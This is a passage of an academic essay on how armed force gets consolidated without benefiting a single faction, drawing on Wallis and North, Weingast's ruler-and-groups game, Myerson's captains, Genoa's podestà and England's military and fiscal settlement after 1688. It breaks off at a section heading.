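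The system needed two guilds. Wallis argued that if only one organization exists, nobody outside it can make it keep its promises, so it cannot be a credible third party to anyone's contract. In the story of the two specialists in violence, each can guarantee the bargains the other makes with his clients. This reverses a central assumption of Hobbes's argument, because enforcement comes from several organizations instead of one.

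But the guilds did not enforce one law for all. A merchant whose town had no guild in the system got no protection from it. Wallis and North (2010), in *Defining the State*, call rules of this kind anonymous. An anonymous rule lets strangers deal with one another but treats them according to the organization they belong to. Unbiased enforcement alone does not make a rule impersonal, since a court may faithfully apply one law to nobles and another to merchants. Wallis and North criticized earlier work, including North's own, for treating anonymous and impersonal rules as the same. They admit that the line can blur. American citizenship is membership in an organization, but they regard the rights attached to it as effectively impersonal because so many people hold it.

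An example in Wallis's 2017 paper helps to separate what unified force adds from what impartiality adds. Two powerful men start a business. One does the daily work, but his partner cannot see how hard he tries, so he signs a promissory note for $50,000 that the partner may call in at any time. If he would gain less than $50,000 by shirking, and the partner expects more than $50,000 from continuing the business, the work gets done and the partner doesn't call in the note. The arrangement depends on a court that would enforce the note, even though neither man expects to use it.

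Now take six such men, ranked by strength, and a court that always rules for the stronger party. The court needs no army, because the winner can collect by himself. A strong man can rely on a note that a weaker man signed, but not the other way round. Of the 30 possible pairings of signer and holder, 15 work. Wallis's point is that even this corrupt court is far better than none. The same counting covers other cases, including a ruler like the one Hobbes described:

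| Who enforces the notes | Pairings that work, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Two hostile groups of three, each with its own court that favors the stronger party | 6 |
| One court that favors the stronger party, in peacetime | 15 |
| A ruler, himself one of the six, who judges the other five impartially but answers to no court | 25 |
| One court that treats all six alike | 30 |

Unified force keeps the number of enforceable pairings from falling from 15 to 6 when factions quarrel. It could also raise the number to 25, but only if the ruler ignores rank when he judges his subjects. He may not want to, because he often needs the support of the highest-ranking subjects. In the last five pairings the ruler is the debtor, and no amount of force in his own hands can make those enforceable.

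### Coordination before coercion

Wallis and North had reason to doubt a premise their own book shared with Weber, that thinking about the state should start from violence. They observe that one person cannot coerce a group for long, because everyone has to sleep. A ruler needs an armed organization, and something other than fear of him has to hold it together. They therefore define the state as "the organization that organizes other organizations". In most societies, this is a network of powerful groups that support one another's arrangements. These groups set up the government, the public part of the network, for their own purposes.

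On this definition, a government with a large army is still weak if private groups can run their affairs without its support, because it then cannot discipline or disband them. Wallis had reached a similar conclusion about law. A government that imposed the same rules on every member of the dominant coalition would abolish the privileges that keep the coalition together, including those of its own supporters. However strong the government is, its ability to enforce impersonal rules therefore depends on what the powerful groups want.

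Wallis and North conclude that open access "requires that the government become the state". The government offers a public list of legal forms, such as the company, the church, the school and the political party, which any citizen may use. It withholds recognition from organizations that break the rules, the most important of which forbids private violence. Powerful groups then depend on the government for their legal standing, whereas before the change the government depended on them for its existence.

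Powerful people would accept this only if they gained from it, and Wallis and North explain the gain partly with an example from basketball. The Los Angeles Lakers paid Kobe Bryant about $21 million for the 2008–09 season. If he would have played for $1 million, he earned a rent of about $20 million from the sport. But other teams would have paid him nearly as much, so only about $1 million of the rent depended on the Lakers. The rest depended on a successful league, which needs rules that the public considers fair. As people's opportunities outside their own organization improve, they have more reason to defend general rules and less reason to defend the organization. Wallis and North don't think this is enough, because people can usually leave others to defend the rules and may sometimes gain more by cheating.

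They put more weight on the elite's fear of its own members. In their account, even when civilian organizations are strong enough to trust the government with all the soldiers, one faction may still capture it and use economic privileges to ruin the others. The best protection is a rule that lets anyone form an organization, because a group that loses its position can then regroup and compete. In the 1820s, for instance, Alexander Baring and Nathan Rothschild, two of London's leading financiers, asked Parliament for a charter to break a century-old marine insurance duopoly, and Parliament at first blocked them. Britain adopted general incorporation in 1844.

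The episode shows that excluded members of the elite pressed for wider access, but not that they did so before Britain unified its forces. North, Wallis and Weingast themselves say that Britain had met the military condition in the eighteenth century. Unified force came well before general incorporation, as one would also expect if the concentration reading were right.

The 2010 paper places unified force after civilian organizations but before open access, so only Wallis's later position contradicts the concentration reading outright. *Leviathan Denied* (Wallis 2014) describes government as the organization that publicly announces agreements, and argues that it can enforce impersonal rules only when powerful groups find it in their interest to coordinate on them. In developed societies, Wallis argues, this ability to coordinate leads governments to increase their ability to coerce, "not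 the other way around".

Wallis (2022), in *An Alternative Institutional Approach to Rules, Organizations, and Development*, adds that impersonal rules contribute to development through default rules, which governments enforce but people need not follow. The promissory note is similar in that it gives the partners a legal remedy that shapes their behavior even while it goes unused. If much of the law works this way, a government can be valuable to powerful people long before it can overpower them.

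Critics have sometimes overstated the theory's break with Weber. Gray (2016), in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development*, says the theory starts from the claim that no organization ever holds a monopoly on violence. But Wallis and North say explicitly that governments in open access societies hold a monopoly in Weber's sense. They disagree with the concentration reading about how those governments acquired it.

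### A prediction, and how the other side can answer

If Wallis is right, a government that gains a monopoly of force while the country's powerful groups still live on privilege will not produce impersonal rules. It will protect existing privileges or hand out new ones. A single country could refute this if one organization controlled all the armed force there while the main powerful groups still opposed impersonal rules, and the government imposed those rules anyway and enforced them against its own allies. The rules would also have to outlast the ruler who introduced them.

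Anyone looking for such a country has to avoid a circular argument, because once impersonal rules exist, a defender of the theory can always say that the powerful must have come to want them. Wallis himself concedes that saying elites support such rules when it suits them is not much of an insight. The evidence of what elites wanted therefore has to date from before the change.

It is also hard to tell who controls an army. Hosni Mubarak appeared to rule Egypt securely until 2011, when the police failed to put down a popular uprising and the army reconsidered its support for him. What looks like one ruler's monopoly on force in quiet years may be a coalition. The test must also cover a long period. Wallis warns that a dictator who restores order may bring perhaps 20 years of faster growth without lasting improvement, and he suggests judging economic performance over at least 40 years.

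Germany seems to fit the prediction. It adopted free incorporation in 1870, when it had one of the strongest armies in Europe, but Wallis and North report that the number of business organizations did not increase as a result. According to Wallis, the country repeatedly tried to move to impersonal rules but could not sustain them until after the Second World War. That period included two world wars and a depression, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of unified force.

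A defender of the concentration reading can accept that impersonal rules need powerful supporters but argue that force helps decide who is powerful. A ruler who disarms the great landlords, or takes their land, changes who belongs to the dominant coalition. The remaining members may want general rules that the landlords would have blocked. The postwar histories of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are obvious places to look for this. Where it happens, powerful groups do agree on the rules, but their agreement is partly a result of the monopoly on force.

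Acemoglu and colleagues' model supports this reply, although they built it to explain why states fail to centralize. Elites in the model resist a central state because they expect it to unite their opponents behind demands for public goods. If somebody creates the central state anyway, those demands should follow. The sociologist Charles Tilly found something like this in Britain between 1758 and 1834. As taxes, the national debt and the bureaucracy grew, ordinary people moved from local quarrels to associations and public meetings about matters before Parliament, and Tilly thought the expansion of the state had caused this change. People who demand public goods may not yet be demanding impersonal rules, and they may lose. Still, central power can lead to pressure for general measures without the elite agreeing beforehand.

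The example of the six men and their promissory notes also shows a limit to coordination. Rasmusen (2015), reviewing two books on why people obey the law, judged that coercion seems to dominate law, even though a considerable part of law serves coordination and other uses. A court that favors the stronger party can manage without soldiers, because the winner collects for himself. An impartial court adds the 15 pairings in which the weaker man holds the note. A stronger debtor who loses there will pay only if somebody makes him. The other powerful men might do it, since they want their own notes to be good, but each would rather leave the confrontation to the rest. A standing force under common control would solve that problem. Powerful groups may have to agree before they can create such a force, but until it exists, enforcing their impersonal rules depends on their willingness to fight one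 of their own.

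## How armed force can be unified without passing to one faction

Powerful groups may want a common army to enforce their rules, but whoever commands that army can ignore the rules. Dragu and Polborn (2013) recount in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that Jean Bodin, Thomas Hobbes and the legal philosopher John Austin thought it incoherent for law to limit the government, because the government would have to bind itself. Their objection is hard to answer if the same people command the soldiers, raise the money to pay them and judge complaints about them. The proposed solution is to separate these powers, so that one organization holds all the weapons while groups outside it decide whether to fund it, obey it or remove its leaders.

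### Agreement and the means to punish

In their 2006 paper, North and colleagues call putting all military power in one organization "an enormous threat to the dominant coalition". Civilian members will accept it only if they believe the soldiers won't expel them from the coalition and take their wealth. Two safeguards could support that belief. The coalition must agree on what counts as a legitimate use of force, so that the first breach provokes a wide reaction. Groups without soldiers must also be able to discipline both the government and the army.

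A general who breaks the rules has little to fear unless bankers, churches and merchants can together ruin him and agree that he has done wrong. A rule that troops may enter the capital only at the magistrates' request is therefore more useful than a rule that troops must serve the public good, because a banker and a bishop will usually agree on whether troops have entered the capital.

Organizations matter to both safeguards. A citizen acting alone has little effect on a government and no easy way to find allies, but a company or a church already has a way to get its members to act together. It can notice a breach, tell others and stop doing business with the army. North and colleagues add that penalties are not self-enforcing if only members of the government can impose them, which they regard as usual in a limited access order.

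The economist Yoram Barzel suggested that separate branches, such as an army and a navy, may make it harder to use the military for political ends. But most states with several branches also have a unified command that answers to a political authority. If the branches answered to different politicians, the armed factions that consolidation was meant to remove would return.

If a coalition unifies its army before it has strong civilian organizations, the army's commander may never let them form. Rulers of limited access orders restrict organizations because organized people can resist them. The 2006 paper therefore puts control of the military last among the doorstep conditions, but it does not explain how unarmed organizations could be strong enough to restrain a unified army.

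### A ruler and two groups

Part of the answer comes from a model that Weingast, one of the three authors, published nine years earlier. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler decides whether to violate the rights of one of two groups, both or neither. The groups then decide, at the same time, whether to accept the losses that come with resisting. The ruler keeps power unless both groups resist.

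These invented payoffs reproduce the problem. Each group earns 10 a year if the ruler leaves it alone, and holding office is worth 5 to him. If he robs a group, it loses 5 and he gains 3, with the other 2 wasted. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not it succeeds. If both groups resist, the ruler loses office and the victims get their property back.

| What the ruler does | Who resists | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
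|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robs neither | Nobody | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Robs A | Nobody | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Robs A | A alone | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Robs A | B alone | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Robs A | Both | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Robs both | Nobody | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Robs both | Both | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the ruler robs group A. Group B has lost nothing, so it gets 10 by standing aside and 9 by resisting, whatever A does. A knows that B will stand aside and that resisting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5, so it submits, and the ruler ends up with 8. Robbing both groups would gain him more if they both submitted, but it would give them a common grievance, and each would then want to resist if it expected the other to. A careful ruler therefore robs one group at a time. Weingast called the groups' different positions "asymmetries" and thought that citizens would struggle to overcome them without some central means of coordination.

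Repetition changes B's calculation, because B may be the next victim. Suppose each group values next year's income at 80 percent of this year's, so that losing 1 in every future year is equivalent to losing 4 today. If B helps A remove the ruler, his successors leave both groups alone. If B stands aside, it saves 1 now, but the groups never cooperate again and the ruler robs one of them each year from then on. B does better to help A if its chance of being the victim in any given later year is above 5 percent.

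A ruler who understands this will share what he takes. If he gives B 1 of the 3 each time he robs A, he still ends up with 7, compared with 5 if he robs nobody. B now gains 2 by standing aside this year and expects more payments later, so it helps A only if its own risk is above 25 percent. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Congo for three decades, is a standard example of a leader who kept his opponents divided in this way. Equal strength does not protect A, as with the nine groups in Fearon's example.

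An agreed rule helps because B can treat a theft from A as a threat to itself. Suppose both groups have accepted that the ruler may not take property without a court's judgment, and that a group that ignores a breach loses the other's protection. If the ruler then seizes A's property, B learns that he has broken the rule that protects B too, and A knows that B has seen this. This can deter the ruler even if he is not certain that they will resist together. Suppose he gets 5 if he leaves both alone, 8 if he robs A and succeeds, and nothing if he fails. He then holds back once he thinks the chance of joint resistance is above 37.5 percent. If he could take 15 from A instead of 3, that chance would have to be above 75 percent. The comparison supports another claim in the 2006 paper, that successful constitutions limit what anyone can win by controlling the government.

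Experiments suggest that experience alone won't produce the agreement. In *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2014), participants played either a leader or subordinates whose surplus the leader could take. Repeated play was far from enough to deter the leader. Communication between subordinates made a critical difference to how often they resisted together. This gives rulers a reason to ban newspapers and assemblies even when the people who read or attend them are unarmed. However, the participants risked only small sums in a laboratory and faced no violence for communicating.

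The form of the rule also matters. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) modeled a society in which ordinary people do all the enforcing. They argued that people can punish wrongdoing together if they share a way of deciding what is wrong. They also argued that the need for this shared way explains several familiar features of law, including generality, impersonality, openness and stability. If only A has a right, B may treat a violation of that right as a private quarrel.

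In this argument, impersonal rules help restrain the army that enforces them. *The logic of commitment* explains why people might defend such rules even when a particular law hurts them. If they abandon the legal system whenever it is inconvenient, they can't count on others to enforce it when they need it. This reasoning applies only to groups that expect the law to help them fairly often. A group that always loses under the law has no reason to defend it, and a ruler looking for allies would approach that group first.

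Weingast's game assumes, without explaining why, that the ruler falls if both groups resist. If his soldiers would obey any order and he could pay them without either group's help, the two groups could agree to resist and still lose. Agreement among civilians restrains a unified army only if the ruler needs something those civilians can withhold.

### A leader whose supporters can remove him

A ruler may be better off if his soldiers can jointly refuse to serve him. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) begins with a leader who needs captains to win power. He can reward them only after the victory, when he no longer needs all of them. Captains who expect him to break his promises will not fight for him.

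In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects 90 a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. A battle costs each captain 5. When the ruler and his rivals each have 30 captains, the odds are even, and each captain must receive 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. The ruler therefore pays his captains 75 a year and keeps 15.

Keeping that promise is worth 100 to the ruler, after allowing for delay and the risk of losing a later battle. If the captains can punish cheating only by deserting him when the next challenger arrives, he can cheat and keep the full 90 a year until then. That is worth 360, so nobody believes his promise. If the captains meet regularly in a court that can bring him down at once, cheating is worth nothing and he pays. Before the first battle, a leader with such a court can expect a payoff of 50, while a leader without one can expect nothing because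 he can't raise any captains against a rival who has 30.

The court works by letting the captains share information, as the councils do in Boix and Svolik's account of dictatorship. The captains may infer even from an unexplained absence that something is wrong.

Supporting a leader is a coordination problem, because each captain's decision depends on what he expects the others to do. A leader with only six captains, facing a rival with 30, could not pay them enough to fight even if he gave them his entire revenue, because they would so rarely win. Myerson connects this with David Hume's view that governments rest on a common recognition of who rules. An order to march on parliament likewise has almost no force unless officers expect one another to obey it.

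Myerson's results also count against the idea that a check on the ruler requires equal shares. In his model, the leader's captains can remove him, yet they receive just enough to make fighting worthwhile. Myerson compared this arrangement with an oligarchy whose members divide the income equally. Each new oligarch takes a full share, so the members prefer to keep their number small. In his numerical example, the oligarchy settles at 18 captains and, by his formula for battles, would defeat a leader with 30 captains only about 32 percent of the time.

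But the court protects captains, who have soldiers of their own, not merchants or peasants. Myerson describes it as a constitution within a faction, which could exist in any limited access order. His explanation of why leaders accept the court also assumes that they face rivals for power. Once one organization holds all the force, challengers may be rare, and a court that can only refuse to help in the next battle will barely restrain its leader. The court must be able to replace him itself. Civilians can use the same device if they choose the army's political master and can replace him before he has reason to fear a rival army.

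### Genoa's hired magistrate

Medieval Genoa tried to create a neutral armed force while its leading families still had their own armed men. *Self-enforcing Political System and Economic Growth* (Greif 1997) combines the city's history with game theory to explain when its rival clans would cooperate. The clans had founded the commune voluntarily, hoping to gain from joint action, but their need to deter one another limited how far they could cooperate. An outside threat helped hold them together for a time, but it had subsided by 1164, and the clans fought each other repeatedly over the next three decades.

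In 1194 the Genoese began hiring a podestà, a magistrate from another city. He brought his own judges and soldiers and usually governed for a year. The city set conditions to stop him from building a following. He could not marry a Genoese woman or buy property there, officials examined his conduct at the end of his term, and he then had to leave with his men.

Greif analyzed the arrangement as two games. In one, a clan decides whether to attack its rival when the podestà might join the defense, and in the other, the podestà decides whether to conspire with one clan against its rival. The podestà's force had to be large enough to prevent the attack but too small to make the conspiracy worthwhile.

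A simplified version, in which the larger force always wins, shows how narrow this range can be. Suppose each clan has 100 men and the podestà has 30. If one clan attacks the other, it faces 130 men and loses. The podestà could instead help one clan destroy the other in return for a share of the city. But that clan would then have 100 men to his 30 and could refuse to hand over his share, so he does better to keep the peace and collect his salary.

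If one clan grows to 140 men while the other still has 100, the podestà needs more than 40 men to protect the weaker clan. He must also have fewer than 100, so that either clan could cheat him after a conspiracy. A force of 60 would meet both conditions. If the stronger clan grows to 210, he needs more than 110 men but still fewer than 100, which is impossible. On these assumptions, the arrangement can survive considerable inequality between the clans, but it fails once one is more than twice as strong as the other.

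Greif dates the podestà system from 1194 to 1350 and credits it with preventing war between the clans and with a "spectacular economic performance", because the clans could put less into fighting and more into trade. But the podestà did not dominate for that whole period. Two nobles, Oberto Doria and Oberto Spinola, took power as captains in 1270, and in 1339 the Genoese acclaimed Simone Boccanegra, a man from within the city, as their first doge.

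The system failed largely because it contained the rivalry between clans without ending it. The podestà's soldiers could stop one year's attack, but they gave nobody a reason to leave his clan. Each clan was safe only while it was strong enough for the podestà's help to matter, so it had a continuing reason to recruit followers and fortify its houses. Growing wealth gave the clans more to spend on both. *A theory of endogenous institutional change* (Greif and Laitin 2004) extended the game-theoretic view of institutions to cases like Genoa's, in which an institution gradually alters the conditions that support it.

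Genoa therefore never reached consolidated control of force, and its leading families continued to run the city. It is better evidence for how rivals can create an impartial enforcer than for how they can disarm. But the clans controlled the podestà through more than their soldiers. They chose him, paid him and judged his conduct, and he knew he would soon have to leave. A government can keep those powers over a general after its supporters have given up their private armies.

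### The army's own interests

The podestà's force was small by design. A national army usually can't be, because it has to defeat foreign enemies and rebels. An army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to seize it, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. The soldiers themselves are then a danger, as well as any faction that might use them.

Suppose that control of the state is worth 100 to the officers and that a failed coup leaves them with nothing. They stay loyal if their pay is worth at least 100 multiplied by their chance of success. A small army with a 20 percent chance must receive 20, and a large one with a 70 percent chance must receive 70. The government may agree to pay 70 during a war. When the war ends, it will want to cut the payment, and officers who expect the cut have a reason to attempt a coup while they are still strong.

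Timothy Besley and James Robinson examined this commitment problem in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (2010). A government that can't convince soldiers it will keep paying them well may prefer an army too weak to threaten it, even if this leaves the country less well defended. A weak army is easier for civilians to control, but it undermines the reason for having a unified army, because the government may be unable to suppress private ones.

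*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), by Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, models an elite that builds up an army to repress everyone else. The elite has to offer the soldiers high pay and other concessions, and if these fall short, the soldiers may take power. A strong army also endangers any democracy that follows, because the new government would like to shrink it, and soldiers who foresee this have a motive to overthrow the government first. In the model, greater inequality makes such coups harder to prevent. This counts against the concentration reading, because an elite that unifies force to defend its privileges may create the main obstacle to giving them up.

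Later work disputes the simple form of the dilemma. R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that soldiers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies. If a foreign power would defeat the new regime half the time, the large army's chance of seizing and keeping power falls from 70 to 35 percent, and the pay needed to keep it loyal falls to 35. A serious threat can therefore make an army more loyal. In their account, the risk comes from uncertainty, because officers may think the enemy is weaker than the ruler does, and he may then offer them too little. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), by Jack Paine, adds that soldiers can also betray a ruler by standing aside and letting his opponents win. Their choice depends partly on how they expect to fare under the next government.

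These replies concern the odds of a successful coup, but civilians can also reduce what officers gain from one. Suppose that after a coup, taxpayers hide their income, banks stop lending and officials stay at home, so that controlling the state is worth 30 to the officers instead of 100. With a 70 percent chance of success, a coup is then worth 21 to them instead of 70. The government can afford a large army without paying it 70, and civilians can bring this about without soldiers of their own. Guimaraes (2016) studies a related limit in a model where an "incumbent army" makes the rules for its own benefit, and private investment requires institutions that stop those in power from taking the returns.

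The threat is weaker where wealth comes from natural resources. Officers who seize an oil field can hire a few foreign engineers and ignore most of the population. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's model also implies that such wealth makes coups against democracies more likely. Civilians may also fail to act together, because closing a bank is expensive for its owners and the officers can offer a monopoly to the first banker who reopens. The second safeguard therefore depends on the first, as it did in Weingast's game.

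### What the groups must be equal in

"Parity" can refer to two kinds of strength. One is fighting strength, which is the kind meant in the elite parity of the two specialists in violence. The other is the ability to withhold, which factions share when each supplies money, obedience or recognition that the organization commanding the army cannot do without. Consolidating control of force ends parity in fighting strength but can leave parity in the ability to withhold intact. On the reconciled account, consolidation is safe only when factions have this second kind of parity.

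A parliament that votes the army's pay for a year at a time can let the money run out. Officers and conscripts can refuse an order if enough of them expect others to refuse, although automated forces would remove this check. Courts, churches and foreign lenders can decline to recognize whoever has seized power, which makes it harder for the new ruler to collect taxes or borrow. When these groups can withhold money, obedience or recognition, the army's commanders depend, in Wallis and North's terms, on the organizations they might want to attack.

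Two groups with unequal wealth can each stop an army by withholding revenue, but only if the inequality stays within limits. Suppose they provide all of a government's revenue of 100, and the army costs 60. If they pay 55 and 45, neither group's money can fund the army alone, so each can stop it. If they pay 80 and 20, the larger group's money is enough, and the ruler can ignore the smaller group. Both are protected only while each pays between 40 and 60. If the army costs 90, each group's share can lie anywhere between 10 and 90. If it costs less than 50, no division protects both groups, because at least one can always pay for the army alone.

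An expensive army may thus be easier to control than a cheap one, as long as the money comes from people who can refuse to pay. This reverses the usual worry about large armies, but only for control through funding. A costly army that can collect its own taxes at gunpoint is not under control. The funders must still be able to refuse after the first attempt to take their money by force, and that again depends on whether soldiers obey and whether other groups treat the attempt as a breach.

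With three groups, parity in revenue has the same weakness as parity in arms. If each group pays a third of the revenue and the army costs no more than two-thirds of it, any two groups can fund the army and use it against the third, unless they expect to need the same protection later.

The reconciliation also makes a claim about timing that historical evidence can contradict. Groups outside the army must be able to withhold what it needs before it comes under one command, and they must keep that ability afterwards, even if parity in fighting strength disappears. If a country unified its forces while its civilian organizations were weak and still became an open access order, either those organizations grew under the army's protection or something else restrained its commanders.

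## England and the United States: stalemate among elites and the growth of central force

Writers who think that evenly matched elites lead to open access most often cite England and the United States. In each country, rival groups failed to dominate one another and agreed on constitutional limits that outlasted those groups. Both countries also ended up with a powerful central army, so they can also be cited to support the view that concentrated coercion comes first. The order of events therefore matters, especially whether civilians could withhold money or obedience before one organization controlled the soldiers.

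### England under one army

The English Civil War began in 1642, partly over who would pay for and command the country's forces. In the 1630s, without Parliament's consent, Charles I had taxed towns to enlarge his navy. The tax nominally replaced the ships they had once supplied. North and colleagues regard the dispute over this tax as constitutional. Ships and money that had been scattered among towns were coming under central control, and the Crown and Parliament disputed which of them would exercise it.

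Parliament's side won outright. Its New Model Army, formed in 1645, beat the king in 1646 and his supporters again in 1648 and 1651, and it conquered Scotland and Ireland. But the army's officers turned on Parliament. In December 1648 they expelled the members who wanted to negotiate with Charles, and the remaining members set up a court that sentenced him to death. In 1653 Oliver Cromwell used soldiers to close what was left of Parliament, and he soon ruled as Lord Protector. After he died in 1658, his generals quarreled and their troops went unpaid. General George Monck marched south from Scotland in 1660 and brought back the expelled members, who called the elections that led to the return of Charles II.

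The Interregnum was the closest England came to a pure test of the view that concentrated coercion comes first, and it counts against that view. The army controlled almost all the armed force in England, Scotland and Ireland, but no civilian body could hold it to any rule. The regime collapsed within two years of Cromwell's death.

These years also complicate the parity reading, because the royalists lost all three civil wars. Olson wrote that the wars had no lasting winners and that after Cromwell nobody had the power to defeat everyone else. The victors failed because they never found a form of government that landowners and taxpayers would support without soldiers standing by, a political deadlock that arose despite their military victories.

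### The invasion of 1688

The restored monarchy nearly ended the deadlock in its own favor. Acts of 1661 and 1662 gave the king sole command of the militia. A friendly Parliament granted James II his main revenues for life after he succeeded his brother Charles in 1685. He enlarged his army to about 20,000 men after a failed rebellion that summer, and to about 40,000 by the autumn of 1688. Parliament did not sit after November 1685, and James began replacing the local officials who controlled elections. Olson concedes that the Stuart kings might have overpowered their opponents if their mistakes had not united nearly all the normally hostile parties against them.

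James's opponents were united, but they removed him only with the help of an invading army. William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic and James's son-in-law, landed in southwest England in November 1688 with about 15,000 soldiers. James had more men, but senior officers deserted him and he fled to France. Dutch troops held London while an elected Convention debated who should rule. In February 1689 it offered the throne jointly to William and his wife Mary.

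A foreign army decided who would govern England in 1688, which weakens England's value as evidence for the parity reading. Olson counted England's transition as spontaneous, unlike those that foreign victors brought about after 1945. The historian Jonathan Israel argued in *The Anglo-Dutch Moment* (1991) that the Dutch state mounted the 1688 expedition for its own purposes, above all to bring England into the coming war with France.

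After the invasion brought James down, William and the English each needed something from the other that they could not easily take by force, mainly because of the war with France. This shaped the terms on which William replaced James. William had the most reliable army in the country and might have tried to rule as James had. However, he had come for English money and ships, and he needed his best regiments on the Continent. The English could refuse him taxes, but he could also refuse to stay, and he told leading peers that he would go home rather than serve as a regent.

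Ireland is a useful comparison because William also fought there, defeating James's mostly Catholic supporters in 1690 and 1691. Over the next two decades, Protestants barred Catholics from Parliament, from keeping weapons and from buying land. The historian J. G. Simms estimated that the Catholic share of Irish land fell from about 22 percent in 1688 to 14 percent in 1703. The victors needed nothing the losers could withhold, and they wrote rules that openly favored themselves. England and Ireland also differed in religion and in their history of conquest, so the contrast is suggestive rather than conclusive.

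### How Parliament kept hold of the army

The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep an army in England in peacetime without Parliament's consent. It set no penalty for a king who kept one anyway, so enforcing it depended on what Parliament could withhold from him.

Parliament could refuse to authorize military discipline. In March 1689 a regiment at Ipswich declared for James and would not sail for the Continent. Ordinary English law dealt poorly with mutiny at home, so Parliament passed the Mutiny Act, which let military courts impose the death penalty for mutiny and desertion. The first act lasted only about seven months, and Parliament then renewed it, usually for a year at a time. A king who stopped calling Parliament would have lost his legal means of disciplining soldiers. But Parliament had less leverage than this suggests, because the army carried on without the act for more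 than three years after Parliament let it lapse in 1698.

Money mattered more. James had shown what a king could do with revenues granted for life, and in 1690 Parliament granted William and Mary customs duties for only four years. Parliament has met every year since 1689, mainly because governments could not pay for their wars without it.

The limits on the king's military power were clearest after England made peace with France in 1697. William wanted to keep a large army because he expected another war. His critics, led by the pamphleteer John Trenchard, argued that no country with a standing army could stay free. In 1698 the House of Commons voted £350,000 for the army, enough for about 10,000 men. A year later it cut the number in England to 7,000 and required them all to be native subjects. William, who had taken the country with an army ten years earlier, had to send home his Dutch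 guards. He drafted a speech of abdication but never gave it.

He gave way, although he could perhaps have afforded a small force. At £35 a man, the £700,000 a year that Parliament granted him for life in 1698 would have paid for 20,000 soldiers if he had spent nothing on his household or civil government. But it would have covered only about an eighth of the recent war's annual cost. Parliament's control over funding was therefore strongest when the army was large, as the reconciled account predicts.

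War then made the state much larger. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer put together these annual averages for Britain's major wars:

| War | Soldiers | Sailors | Spending per year | Taxes per year | Debt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1689–1697 | 76,000 | 40,000 | £5.5 million | £3.6 million | £16.7 million |
| 1702–1713 | 93,000 | 43,000 | £7.1 million | £5.4 million | £36.2 million |
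| 1739–1748 | 62,000 | 50,000 | £8.8 million | £6.4 million | £76.1 million |

Brewer used such figures to attack the old idea that eighteenth-century Britain had a weak state. People paid high taxes partly because their representatives had agreed to them. He also traced some of the tax administration to the years before 1688, when the Crown took collection back from private contractors. Strong central administration and parliamentary consent thus had partly separate origins.

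Taxes covered only about two-thirds of spending in the first of these wars, which gave lenders power over the armed forces too. North and colleagues show how this worked in the navy. In 1665 suppliers lent to the navy through an official, Denis Gauden, whom the navy owed £425,993. Whether a supplier got paid depended on his connections, so few outsiders competed for the business. In the eighteenth century the navy paid with bills that anyone could sell in London for cash. If it fell behind on payments, the price of its bills dropped and its next purchases cost more.

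The change also made the navy more effective. In 1693 the fleet failed to protect a merchant convoy, and the French captured 92 ships and sold them for more than their navy's whole budget for the previous year. Around 1700 no navy could keep a large fleet at sea for much more than a month before bad food disabled the crews. During the Seven Years' War, in the mid-1700s, Admiral Hawke's fleet stayed off the French coast for six months, supplied by large firms that competed for contracts. The navy could not have fought this way without lenders and merchants, who had no weapons of their own.

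Britain's reliance on ships may have made its armed forces easier to control in another way. A fleet can't occupy a capital or collect taxes inland, and an island can disband most of its soldiers after a war. Neither reading accounts for this advantage, which countries with long land borders lacked.

### Why the settlement lasted

Olson attributes the settlement to a stalemate among the victors, who preferred a Parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights as insurance.

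North and Weingast offered a more institutional explanation in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Earlier kings had forced people to lend to them, delayed repayment and dismissed judges who ruled against them. After 1688 the king could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament, and a king who tried might be deposed, as James had been. Lenders responded quickly, and according to North and colleagues, public debt grew from about 5 percent of national output to 40 percent in less than a decade.

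Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in a 2006 study of British debt that interest rates stayed high for decades after 1688 and rose and fell with wars. In *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), David Stasavage linked lenders' confidence to which party held power. Many government creditors backed the Whigs, who drew support from commerce, and loans were cheaper under the Whigs than under the Tories. He argues that a parliament protects creditors only if they belong to the coalition that controls it. The lasting fall in interest rates came with the long period of Whig rule after 1714.

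In *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* (2011), Steven Pincus and James Robinson agreed with North and Weingast that 1688 was a turning point but doubted that the Bill of Rights was the cause, since it contained little that was new and no means of enforcement. In their view, Parliament gained power in practice because the king needed money, and policy changed because the Whigs had a program to promote manufacturing, whereas many Tories thought that wealth came mainly from land. The Whigs founded the Bank of England in 1694.

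If property became safe because one party won, parity between the parties cannot be the whole explanation. But the two parties alternated in power for 25 years after 1688 before the Whigs won, and during that time neither could abolish Parliament or rule without it. Parliament seems to have survived because of this balance, though lenders may have come to trust it because the Whigs later became dominant.

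Robert Brenner placed the decisive change much earlier. In *Merchants and Revolution* (1993), he argued that by the seventeenth century English landlords lived on commercial rents from tenant farmers and no longer depended on armed followers. They wanted a state strong enough to protect their property but not a king who could tax it at will, and constitutional change followed from their economic power. If Brenner is right, most of the English elite had given up private armies before the civil war, and its power came from its ability to refuse taxes. His argument also explains why landowners accepted a central army once they controlled its funding. It explains the civil war less well, because landlords fought on both sides. Brenner attributed the split largely to fear of Parliament's radical allies in London.

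### From shared privileges to open access in Britain

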